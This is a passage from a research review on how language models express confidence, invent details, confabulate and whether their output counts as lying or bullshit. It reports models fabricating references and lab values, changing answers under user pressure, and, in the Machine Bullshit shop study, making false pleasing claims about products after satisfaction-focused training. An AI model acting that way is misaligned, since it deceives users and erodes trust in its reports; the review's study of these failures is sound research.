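*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and a quarter were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a given day. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer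 who had internet access and a minute per question.

The benchmark gives only weak evidence for its main finding, that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The supposedly better-calibrated Claude Opus 4.6 has the same Brier score to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A more useful finding is that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Strong models also tended to report 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but got far more than a quarter right, perhaps because some of the options gave the answer away.

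A model whose stated confidence is well calibrated may still change its answer when a user disagrees. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported somewhat higher confidence when it was right, but it was extremely prone to change its answer when a user contradicted it. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) found that seven older models were best calibrated when a user called a statement true and worst when the user called it false. However, every statement in the test was true, so a model that confidently agreed with every user would look perfectly calibrated in the first condition and very badly calibrated in the second. The result may therefore mostly measure how readily models agree.

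### How sure the wording sounds

Assertiveness is harder to score because it depends on how readers interpret a sentence. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had 14 people rate the assertiveness of 800 passages, including newspaper comments and arguments written by models. They trained GPT-4o to predict the ratings, and its error was less than half that of earlier scoring methods. When they used it to score a model's explanations of whether political statements were true, assertiveness had a correlation of only 0.3 with the model's certainty (0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one).

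In a survey of 467 Americans, the scorer agreed moderately well with how assertive people found the explanations, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with the model's certainty. The survey exaggerates this mismatch because the researchers had rewritten many of the explanations to sound more or less assertive, which would weaken any link with certainty. Among the unaltered explanations, the correlation was 0.14. The researchers' measure of "internal certainty" was the model's reported confidence, rescaled to fit its accuracy, so the study compares two things that the model wrote.

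Newer studies often have another language model judge the wording. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the judge splits an answer into assertions and estimates, from the wording alone, how likely each one is to be true. Oddly, an answer that dodges the question, such as "I don't know", gets the top score of 1, the same as a very assertive answer.

*MetaFaith* (2025) combines such scores with internal confidence. For a response R to a question Q, with N assertions, its measure of faithfulness is

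$$F(Q,R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

Here dec is how decisive assertion A sounds and conf is the model's internal confidence in it. One of the paper's examples is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose the judge scores decisiveness at 1 for the profession and 0.5 for the year, while repeated sampling puts internal confidence at 1 and 0.9. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so faithfulness is 0.8, and the wording is underconfident about the year.

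Under this formula, a model that always sounds certain scores well if its internal confidence is usually high. To prevent this, researchers average the scores within each level of internal confidence and then across the levels. The model then scores close to 1 at high confidence levels and close to 0 at low ones, which averages to about 0.5. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) therefore treats 0.5 as no link between wording and confidence, and 1 as a perfect match.

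*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this measure to models that write out long working before they answer. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, scored between about 0.65 and 0.79, so their wording partly reflected their internal confidence. The strength of this link depends on how internal confidence is measured. Its correlation with decisiveness was 0.63 when the researchers used token probabilities, but 0.10 when they resampled each step and checked whether the new versions agreed with the original.

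A model's wording can match its internal confidence while both are far too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B's working had an average decisiveness of 0.68 and its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the measure, but it answered only 6% of the questions correctly. The comparison is a little unfair because a solution can contain many correct steps and still end in a wrong answer, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

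Hedging can also be a matter of style. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama 3.1 model with a version trained on long worked solutions. On graduate-level questions, the training cut average decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46, as the model wrote more expressions of hesitation and self-correction. Its internal confidence rose slightly on both measures, so a reader would have been wrong to take the added hesitation as a sign of doubt.

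A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way. If it always used "perhaps" when its internal confidence was 80%, a reader could learn to translate the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase in one set and used those averages to predict confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on other sets. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all carried similar levels of confidence.

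Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across sets. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can therefore learn more from whether that model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

### Certain errors about known facts

Even if a model's wording matched its internal confidence exactly, it would still state some errors with confidence, and some of these would concern facts it can otherwise state correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors, and *HACK* (Simhi and colleagues) extended the search. In both studies, the researchers changed the prompt to elicit wrong answers to questions the model could otherwise answer correctly.

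They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary, so a low value indicates certainty. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Wrong answers are rare, so keeping the natural proportions would have lowered the cut-off and labelled more errors as certain.

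*HACK* classed between 9% and 43% of errors despite knowledge as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Errors despite knowledge affected at most 14% of known questions, so the certain ones affected no more than about 6% of known questions. Certain errors also appeared in chatbots and in a larger model with 27 billion weights.

The label "certain" can overstate a model's confidence. In one test of Mistral-7B, the cut-off for certainty was a first-token probability of only 0.5. For the chatbot version of the same model, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, which is easier to call certain. Unless a cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, some errors will count as certain. These errors also recur across prompts, which is better evidence that they are more than noise. With certainty measured by first-token probability, Llama's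 sets of certain errors on Natural Questions overlapped by about 26% after a change of prompt, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

Such errors are hard to prevent with methods that work well on average. One common method has the model abstain when its certainty is low, so it will tend to let through exactly the errors about which the model is certain. Simhi and colleagues therefore report the share of certain errors that a method prevents:

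$$\text{CM-Score} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|C|}$$

C is the set of errors the model makes with certainty despite knowing the answer, and M is the set of errors that the method prevents. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 20 are certain. A method that prevents 75 of the 80 uncertain errors and 5 of the 20 certain ones prevents 80% overall, but its CM-Score, the share of certain errors it prevents, is only 0.25. In the experiments, certainty-based methods also prevented a smaller share of certain errors than of errors overall. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer worked even less well on certain errors. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, did better because they don't rely on the answer's probability alone.

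### Ignorance and overconfidence

A model can be ignorant without being overconfident, and overconfident without being ignorant. *HACK* sorts errors along similar lines, by knowledge and certainty, but its certainty is internal. It calls a low-certainty error about an unknown fact "informed hedging", even if the answer contains no hedge and the reader gets no warning. Judged by what the reader sees, the combinations look like this:

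| | Confidence fits | Confidence is too high |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact | It gives the right birthday with 99% confidence, and 99% of such answers are right | It can name the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but under another prompt it flatly answers "Arctic fox" |
| The model does not know the fact | It offers "3 July" as a blind guess with a 0.3% chance of being right | It writes "definitely 3 July" |

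A model that learned a thousand more birthdays would have fewer gaps in its knowledge, but it could state its remaining guesses just as firmly as before. Training it to label those guesses as guesses would reduce its overconfidence, even if it learned no new dates.

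## Inventing content instead of admitting ignorance

Gap-filling occurs when a model makes up a specific detail, such as a name, date, number or reference, that was missing from both what it learned and what the user supplied, even though its instructions allowed it to write "I don't know" or leave a blank. A made-up date is still gap-filling if the model labels it as a guess.

### Five test cases

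Suppose a student asks for a study showing that chewing gum improves recall, and the model gives an author, title, journal and year for a paper that nobody wrote. If the model had learned of no such study, it invented the reference when it could have said that it knew of none. Some wrong references come mostly from what the model learned. If it names a real paper but gets the year wrong, it made up at most the year.

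Questions about people who don't exist avoid the problem of proving that a model lacks a fact, because a fictitious chemist has no birth date to know. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) studies a similar case, in which a model fabricates facts about entities unknown to it. A birth date given for a fictitious chemist still might not be invented, because the model may have confused the name with a real chemist's and given his date.

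Information can also be missing from a document. Suppose a doctor pastes in a blood test that has no potassium result and asks for a table of the main readings. If the model writes "4.1" in the potassium row, it has invented a result, even though 4.1 is a normal value and may be close to the truth. But if the doctor's software rejects any table with an empty cell, the model has no way to abstain, and someone should fix the software.

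When a user asks for a story about an imaginary chemist, the model has to invent her birthday because she has none until somebody writes one. No information is missing, so the invented date doesn't fill a gap, as it would in a biography of a real chemist.

The hardest case is a falsehood that someone else invented. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg made up an eye disease called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts and two research reports about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. The reports listed a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". Chatbots then described the disease as real, and Microsoft Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare.

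These chatbots repeated a falsehood rather than inventing one. Training them to abstain when they lack information would probably not have helped, because they did have information about bixonimania, although it was wrong. If a chatbot had added a number of Swedish patients when none of the planted texts gave one, it would have invented that number.

### Confabulation in patients

Many researchers call invented answers "confabulation", a medical term for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive, usually after brain damage. Confabulation is a well-known feature of Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory loss caused by thiamine deficiency, most often in heavy drinkers. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man who had been in a London hospital for about ten weeks but thought it was two days. He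 said that his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited every week. He also said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had held that job 30 years earlier.

In 1987, Kopelman distinguished spontaneous confabulations, which arise unprompted, from provoked ones, which are false answers to questions that test memory. Provoked confabulations may be fairly normal. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* compares them to the errors healthy people make when trying to reconstruct a weak memory, for example after a long delay. It adds that some researchers doubt that the two types are distinct.

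In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) compared the two kinds of confabulation in 16 patients with severe amnesia. They classed a patient as a spontaneous confabulator only if the patient acted on false memories, and they measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words patients added when recalling a list. One woman, whose children were all adults, packed her suitcase to go and feed her little boy, but she added no false words to the list. Another woman added 37 false words but never confabulated in conversation. Schnider and colleagues concluded that these are separate disorders rather than mild and severe forms of the same one.

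The team also tested the popular theory that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory. They mixed 15 questions about real things with 15 about things that don't exist, such as "Where is Premont?" On average, healthy people answered 0.8 of the fake questions, spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 and the other patients answered 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The more telling result is that two of those five answered no fake questions, so a person can evidently confabulate without being inclined to fill every gap.

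Kopelman's patient fits this pattern. His tests included questions to which the expected answer was "I don't know". In response to these, he invented one answer about general knowledge, that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur, and five about his own life. Two healthy people averaged two invented answers in each category.

Some of these patients are remembering real events but placing them at the wrong time. Schnider and colleagues showed patients a series of pictures and, an hour later, a second series made from the same pictures. The spontaneous confabulators were much more likely than the others to think that a picture from the first series had already appeared in the second. The man who remembered last year's work as an aircraft technician may have made a similar mistake. So "confabulation" is an awkward name for gap-filling even in patients, before researchers apply it to language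 models.

### Three definitions for language models

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random draws when it samples tokens. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it was trained on a common misconception.

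For Kim and colleagues, a confabulation is almost the opposite: an error that survives every rephrasing, without any expression of doubt.

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, looks at the content of a single answer. He uses a sentence encoder, a program that turns each text into a point on a high-dimensional sphere and places texts with similar wording and topics close together. The "plausibility region" of a question contains the points for answers that share vocabulary, names and sentence patterns with well-supported answers. A response r to a question q is a confabulation if its point lies outside that region:

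$$\hat{\phi}(r) \notin \mathcal{P}_q$$

Marín's examples of confabulation include invented institutions and mechanisms. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney", he classes the answer as a factual error rather than a confabulation, because "Sydney" lies in the same region as "Canberra".

Farquhar and colleagues' example question, "What is the target of Sotorasib?", shows how much these definitions differ. Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. A model might answer the question wrongly in several ways.

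| The model's answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Marín |
|---|---|---|---|
| "G12D" at first, then "G12C" on some later tries | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Factual error |
| "G12D" on every try and under every wording, with no doubt expressed | Consistent error | Confabulation | Factual error |
| The same long account of an invented process in the heart every time, always after "I'm not sure, but" | Consistent error | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation, if the account is foreign enough to the question |

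Each definition picks out a different row, so a method that detects confabulations in one sense may miss them in another.

None of the three matches gap-filling either. A model that alternates between G12C and G12D may have learned the right answer and sometimes fail to produce it. A model that never learned the answer may still make the same guess every time, in which case its errors aren't arbitrary. If a chatbot said bixonimania was real however the prompt was worded, it would be confabulating in Kim and colleagues' sense, although it had invented nothing.

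Marín's definition works poorly for inventions that look ordinary. To collect false answers, he had a non-expert respond from memory to questions they couldn't answer, so the person had to fill gaps in their knowledge. This produced 212 pairs of right and wrong answers. One wrong answer, about an American retirement account called a Roth IRA, included a made-up 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory withdrawals from age 65. But it kept to financial vocabulary, so its point lay close to the correct answer's. This answer counts as a confabulation in the dataset, but it seems to be a factual error under the formal definition. Many invented references would probably have the same problem, because a fake title and journal can look just like real ones.

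Some researchers merge the definitions. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or contradictory answers. This combines a possible cause, lack of knowledge, with a possible symptom, varying answers, although either can occur without the other.

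### Permission to say "I don't know"

Whether a model has the option to abstain depends partly on the prompt. The first three instructions Kim and colleagues used left little room for it. One told the model to provide only the entity, date or name that answered the question. The researchers then added a fourth instruction, which asked for the most likely answer but continued, "If uncertain, say: I don't know." They relabelled the errors using the replies to all four instructions.

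The last column of the table below is a calculation and not a result from the study. It gives the labels for an imaginary model that behaves like the real ones under the original instructions but writes "I don't know" every time it has permission, even when it knows the answer.

| Label | Original instructions | Permission added | Imaginary model that always abstains when permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
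| Confabulation (Kim and colleagues) | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 38% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 62% |

The models expressed uncertainty in most of the cases where they had previously confabulated. They may have had some internal signal that they lacked the answers, but acted on it only when the prompt allowed them to. Or they may have written "I don't know" just because the prompt had suggested those words.

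We can't tell from the labels which explanation is right, because the imaginary model gets nearly the same figures with no awareness of its ignorance. A question still counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers it correctly even once under the original instructions, no matter how often it abstains when allowed to, so the table doesn't show needless abstentions.

The shift may also look larger than it is, because a single reply expressing doubt can move a question from confabulation to expressed uncertainty. With ten paraphrases, the new instruction adds at least ten replies per question. If a model abstained at random on 10% of them, at least one of the ten would express doubt 65% of the time. That percentage would be lower if the model tended to abstain on all the paraphrases of a question or none. The 32% therefore doesn't mean that a user who asked one of these questions once,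 with permission to abstain, would usually see "I don't know".

A better test would give a model permission to abstain and compare how often it did so on questions it reliably gets right and on questions it never gets right. If it abstained mostly on the questions it couldn't answer, it would have some usable sign of its own ignorance, whereas equal rates would suggest that it was only responding to the permission.

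*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) comes close to such a test. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 questions. Of these, 153 were about obscure facts that had probably appeared in its training data, and 488 were about events after its training ended. The model abstained 147 times, always on questions about later events. It never abstained on the obscure questions, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards.

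Kazei concludes that a recent date in the question, not the model's uncertainty, triggered the abstentions. This seems to explain the difference between the two groups, since nearly every question about later events named a year. But the model abstained on only 30% of those questions, so the date can't be the whole explanation. Kazei also wrote many of them specifically to elicit abstentions, so they may have contained other cues.

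He then changed the model's activations to push it towards abstaining. Most of its wrong answers now began like abstentions, but only about a third became abstentions, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its activations, worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most abstentions into wrong answers, but correct answers stayed correct. In this model, the push seems to have changed how replies began without changing the model's knowledge.

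Other models may have better internal signals of when they lack the knowledge to answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, activations recorded before the answer predicted its correctness much better than features of the question did. Kazei notes that Llama 3 was trained partly to abstain on questions it had answered confidently but incorrectly, which may explain this result. Kim and colleagues tested a different Llama 3 model and a Gemma model, both much larger than Qwen3-1.7B, so some of these models' abstentions could reflect real differences in their knowledge.

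The evidence suggests that these models abstain far more when the prompt allows it, but it's unclear how well they choose when to abstain. Permission also isn't always enough. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai after being told to answer only if it knew. Because the original instructions in Kim and colleagues' study discouraged abstention, many of the 36% are doubtful examples of gap-filling. The remaining 4% are more likely examples, since the models kept giving wrong answers even when they were allowed to abstain.

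### Abstention with and without reasoning

Writing out its reasoning first may also affect how often a model abstains. *The Character of Confabulation* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on trivia questions with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. With reasoning turned off, the model abstained 69% of the time and got 3% of the questions right. With reasoning turned on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and gave answers that the paper classifies as confabulation on 66%.

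A benchmark that counts only right answers would show an improvement from 3% to 17% but hide the model's shift from mostly abstaining to mostly giving false answers. Some of the improvement came from making more attempts. Without reasoning, the model was right on about 10% of the questions it attempted, so it might have scored around 10% by attempting every question.

The paper uses Kopelman's distinction to classify 29% of responses as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. It bases the labels on how concentrated the token probabilities were, how much the model elaborated, and how far its reported confidence differed from its actual confidence. But every response answered a trivia question, so all the confabulations were provoked in the clinical sense. Schnider and colleagues had also argued against defining the spontaneous type by elaborateness, because a patient can act on a false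 memory that is not elaborate. The labels are better read as separating long, confident fabrications from brief ones.

This very small study covered one model with 1.5 billion weights and 200 responses across both conditions, and the researchers checked their automatic labels against only 50 hand-labelled examples. If each condition had 100 responses, the 66% figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The drop in abstentions from 69% to none is far too large to be chance, but it may be specific to this model. DeepSeek trained it to reason before answering, so turning the reasoning off takes it outside the conditions it was trained for. A model trained to answer both with and without reasoning might abstain at similar rates either way.

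## Mistakes, lies and indifference to truth

To tell mistakes, lies and indifference to truth apart, we have to compare what a speaker says with what she believes. A liar believes that what she says is false. A chatbot that invents a birthday has not necessarily lied, though people sometimes say it has, because the invented date is no evidence that the model believed some other date was correct.

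### What the speaker believes

Suppose someone asks a colleague for the birthday of a researcher born on 14 October.

| What the colleague believes | Her answer | Is it true? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | "3 July" | No | An honest mistake |
| 14 October | "3 July" | No | A lie |
| 3 July | "14 October", to mislead | Yes, by accident | A lie, if lying only requires believing that one's statement is false |
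| She has no idea and doesn't care | "14 October", because it sounds right | Yes, by luck | Bullshit |

"Bullshit" here is a technical term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar keeps track of the truth to steer people away from it, but a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. He doesn't mind whether they believe him, as long as they think he is sincere. This pretence is essential to Frankfurt's account. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that a bullshitter must deceive people about what he is up to, but need not deceive them about the facts or his beliefs.

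Bullshit is therefore different from an unknown claim. The colleague who sincerely misremembers the date makes an unknown claim without bullshitting, and the politician might bullshit about something he would know if he stopped to think.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a related distinction that Evans and colleagues drew in 2021. An honest system accurately reports its own internal representations, while a truthful one accurately reports the state of the world. If a model learned the wrong date, 3 July, from a web page and repeats it, the answer is honest but not truthful. Evans and colleagues thought truthfulness mattered more.

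A model's right answer to one prompt doesn't show that it represented its wrong answer to another as false, so errors despite knowledge, such as Llama's "Arctic fox", aren't necessarily lies. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared models' factual assertions with the output of probes trained on their internal states. Only a few of the mismatches were cases of deception. The paper attributed most of them to different routes by which a model reaches a prediction rather than to a hidden intent to write something false, but warned that later models might be more complicated.

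### The argument that ChatGPT's output is bullshit

In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit. They think "hallucination" is a misleading word because it suggests that the system is trying to describe the world and misperceiving it. Their main argument has five steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit if whoever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
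2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to truth.
4. If it has some, they come from its design. Its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text, not true text, so it is still indifferent.
5. Either way, its output is bullshit.

So far they have argued only that ChatGPT produces what they call soft bullshit, which is indifference to truth without any attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. Hard bullshit includes that attempt, as when the politician in Fisher's example pretends to be sincere. They suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit, because its function is to pass for an ordinary conversational partner. If a function can count as an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what it is.

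"ChatGPT is bullshit" (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) accepts that true sentences are often the most likely ones, so a program that predicts text may be right more often than chance. But human bullshitters are often right too. The paper counts all of ChatGPT's answers as bullshit, including the correct ones, because ChatGPT produces its true and false answers by the same process.

### Objections

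The fourth step infers how a system works from what it was built to do. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that this kind of inference is a mistake. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, not for having true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps them survive. A model might likewise track whether sentences are true because this helps it predict text.

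Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does this. They would count an internal representation as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model to produce text. They think earlier attempts to find beliefs with probes failed because researchers were looking for the wrong thing. Hicks and his co-authors cite an earlier paper by the same pair, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, as a reason to doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs to share. But that paper concludes that the arguments against models having beliefs are misguided and that the question is largely empirical.

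There is some evidence that models have and use an internal signal of this kind, since steering corrected some errors they made despite knowing the answer. But the steering direction might represent something that only correlates with truth in trivia questions, such as how familiar an answer is.

A model could track the truth and still be indifferent to it in Frankfurt's sense. A con artist follows the facts closely because true details make his story convincing, but he abandons them when a false detail works better. To find out whether a model is like this, we have to look at cases where a false answer would be rewarded more than a true one.

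Other critics object that the argument applies too broadly. Wyatt, in *Output first*, a talk on this debate, reports the view of Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) that models trained for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Wyatt also contrasts two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a theory of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft article and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Hicks and his co-authors have to call even the second output bullshit, which would be an odd description of it.

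Wyatt proposes judging the output instead of the process that produced it. On this view, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The definition covers both cases and doesn't require a model to have attitudes. But a sincere colleague who gives the wrong birthday also fails to further the inquiry, so the definition no longer separates bullshit from honest mistakes.

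Fisher doubts the third step. A system with no mental states has no concern for truth, but neither does the wind, which isn't telling anyone to be quiet when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees. Likewise, a model with no intentions may not be saying anything. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" by procedure instead of attitude, as answering a fact-seeking question with a claim that the system has not assessed for truth. In her view, plain next-word prediction meets this definition, but a model that checked its claims against outside sources would not.

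In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. It described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with laughing onlookers and photographs. In November, it answered the same question by saying there was no documented incident of this kind. Fisher thought ChatGPT seemed to have started checking its answers. Two replies can't show this, because sampling alone can produce different answers, and a model could also learn to reject strange stories about politicians without checking them. Her broader point, that a model could be built to check its answers, doesn't depend on the anecdote.

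Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher, Gunkel and Coghlan either miss the original argument or answer only part of it. He rebuts the original argument by distinguishing several philosophical accounts of what a function is. The argument's fourth step does need such an account, because ChatGPT's makers trained it first to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, and it isn't obvious which of these is its function.

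DeVilling agrees that language models produce bullshit but attributes it to this second kind of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. DeVilling argues that the ratings reward fluency and helpfulness but not truth, which makes the system "structurally" indifferent to truth even if nobody intends to deceive. In one of his examples, a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then responded when challenged that it had no access to real-time data. He overstates his case when he writes that truth has no effect on the reward, since raters mark down errors they notice. But his argument is easier to test, because researchers can compare a model before and after RLHF.

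### A shop assistant trained to please

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made this comparison in a simulated online shop. A customer who can see only the prices of three products asks the assistant, a language model, which of them has a feature he needs. The assistant has a private table of each product's features. The researchers made three versions of this table for each of 1,200 scenarios. The cheapest product had the feature in one version, lacked it in another, and had no entry for it in the third. The customer would be happiest if the cheapest product had the feature, so the assistant could please him by claiming that it did.

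They tested two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Another language model then classified what the assistant had claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| The assistant's private table | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Uncertain, before | Uncertain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
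| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

In one scenario, the customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, and the table had no entry for that feature on the cheapest model. Before the training, the assistant said the button was "not specified clearly". After the training, it claimed that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

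The microwave reply is gap-filling, since the assistant could have repeated its earlier answer. The claims in the bottom row of the table are more troubling because they contradict information in the model's prompt. If the model still represented that information correctly, these claims look more like lies than guesses. Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way, with positive claims rising to 79.1% where the entry was missing and 70.9% where the feature was absent.

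Liang and colleagues also conclude that the training increased deception more when the fact was unknown, but this depends on the measure. Positive claims rose by 64 percentage points when the entry was missing and by 56 when the feature was absent. The relative increase was larger when the feature was absent, with positive claims growing almost sixfold, compared with roughly fourfold when the entry was missing.

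After the training, over 80% of the replies got the top satisfaction rating, as intended. But the experiment used small models and an extreme case, in which simulated customers rated a shop assistant. It shows that rewarding a model for pleasing people can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is in a commercial chatbot whose training also rewards correct answers.

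Some of the harm came from replies that might pass a fact-check. Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse off customers were when a reply contained each of several kinds of misleading language. Paltering, or using literally true statements to mislead, became nearly twice as harmful after the training, with its estimated effect on the customer's outcome going from −0.49 to −0.89. The estimated effect of unverified claims hardly changed, going from −0.58 to −0.53.

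### The Bullshit Index

The figures for positive claims compare the assistant's statements with the facts in its table. To compare them with its beliefs, Liang and colleagues introduced the Bullshit Index. For each statement, let p be the model's internal belief that it is true, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is one minus the size of the correlation between the two:

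$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here μ₁ is the average belief behind the "true" claims, μ₀ is the average belief behind the "false" claims, σ_p is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "true". The index is near 0 when claims depend closely on beliefs and near 1 when they hardly do.

Suppose a model's beliefs that four products have a feature are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which have a standard deviation of about 0.354. If it answers yes, no, yes, no, its average belief is 0.55 for the products that got a yes and 0.45 for those that got a no, a difference of 0.1. Half the answers are yes and half are no, so the square root of the product of the two shares is 0.5. That makes r equal to 0.1 ÷ 0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.14, and the index 1 − 0.14, or about 0.86.

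| Claims about the four products | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined, or 1 if no correlation counts as zero |

The second row shows a systematic liar, who gets the same low index as the honest speaker in the first row because both pay attention to the truth. The two differ in the sign of r. An honest mistake doesn't raise the index either, because the model's claim still matches its belief, even though the belief is false.

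In the shop, the index rose by 0.285 after the training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues take this to mean that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than much more confused about it.

The last row of the table shows a problem with this reading. A model that answers yes to everything shows no correlation, whether it is flattering the customer or honestly describing four products that all have the feature.

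The problem also affects models that answer yes most of the time. If a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it answers yes whenever its belief is above some threshold, its claims depend entirely on its beliefs. Its index is 0.15 when the threshold makes it answer yes 40% of the time, and 0.35 when a lower threshold makes it answer yes 83% of the time. Llama-3-8B made about these shares of positive claims before and after training, averaged over the three versions of the table. So a model could show much of the reported rise just by needing less evidence to say yes. That would still be a fault, since the model would be asserting things it thought unlikely, but it would not be indifferent to its own beliefs.

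To measure belief, the researchers asked the model whether the product had the feature, offered it only "yes" and "no", and used the probability of the first token of its answer. If the table has no entry, neither option is right, and a model with no belief still gets a belief score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat training can also distort token probabilities, so a change in the index may partly come from a change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions. At best, the measure compares two outputs of the same model, one to a customer and one to a researcher.

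### Testing honesty with sales pitches

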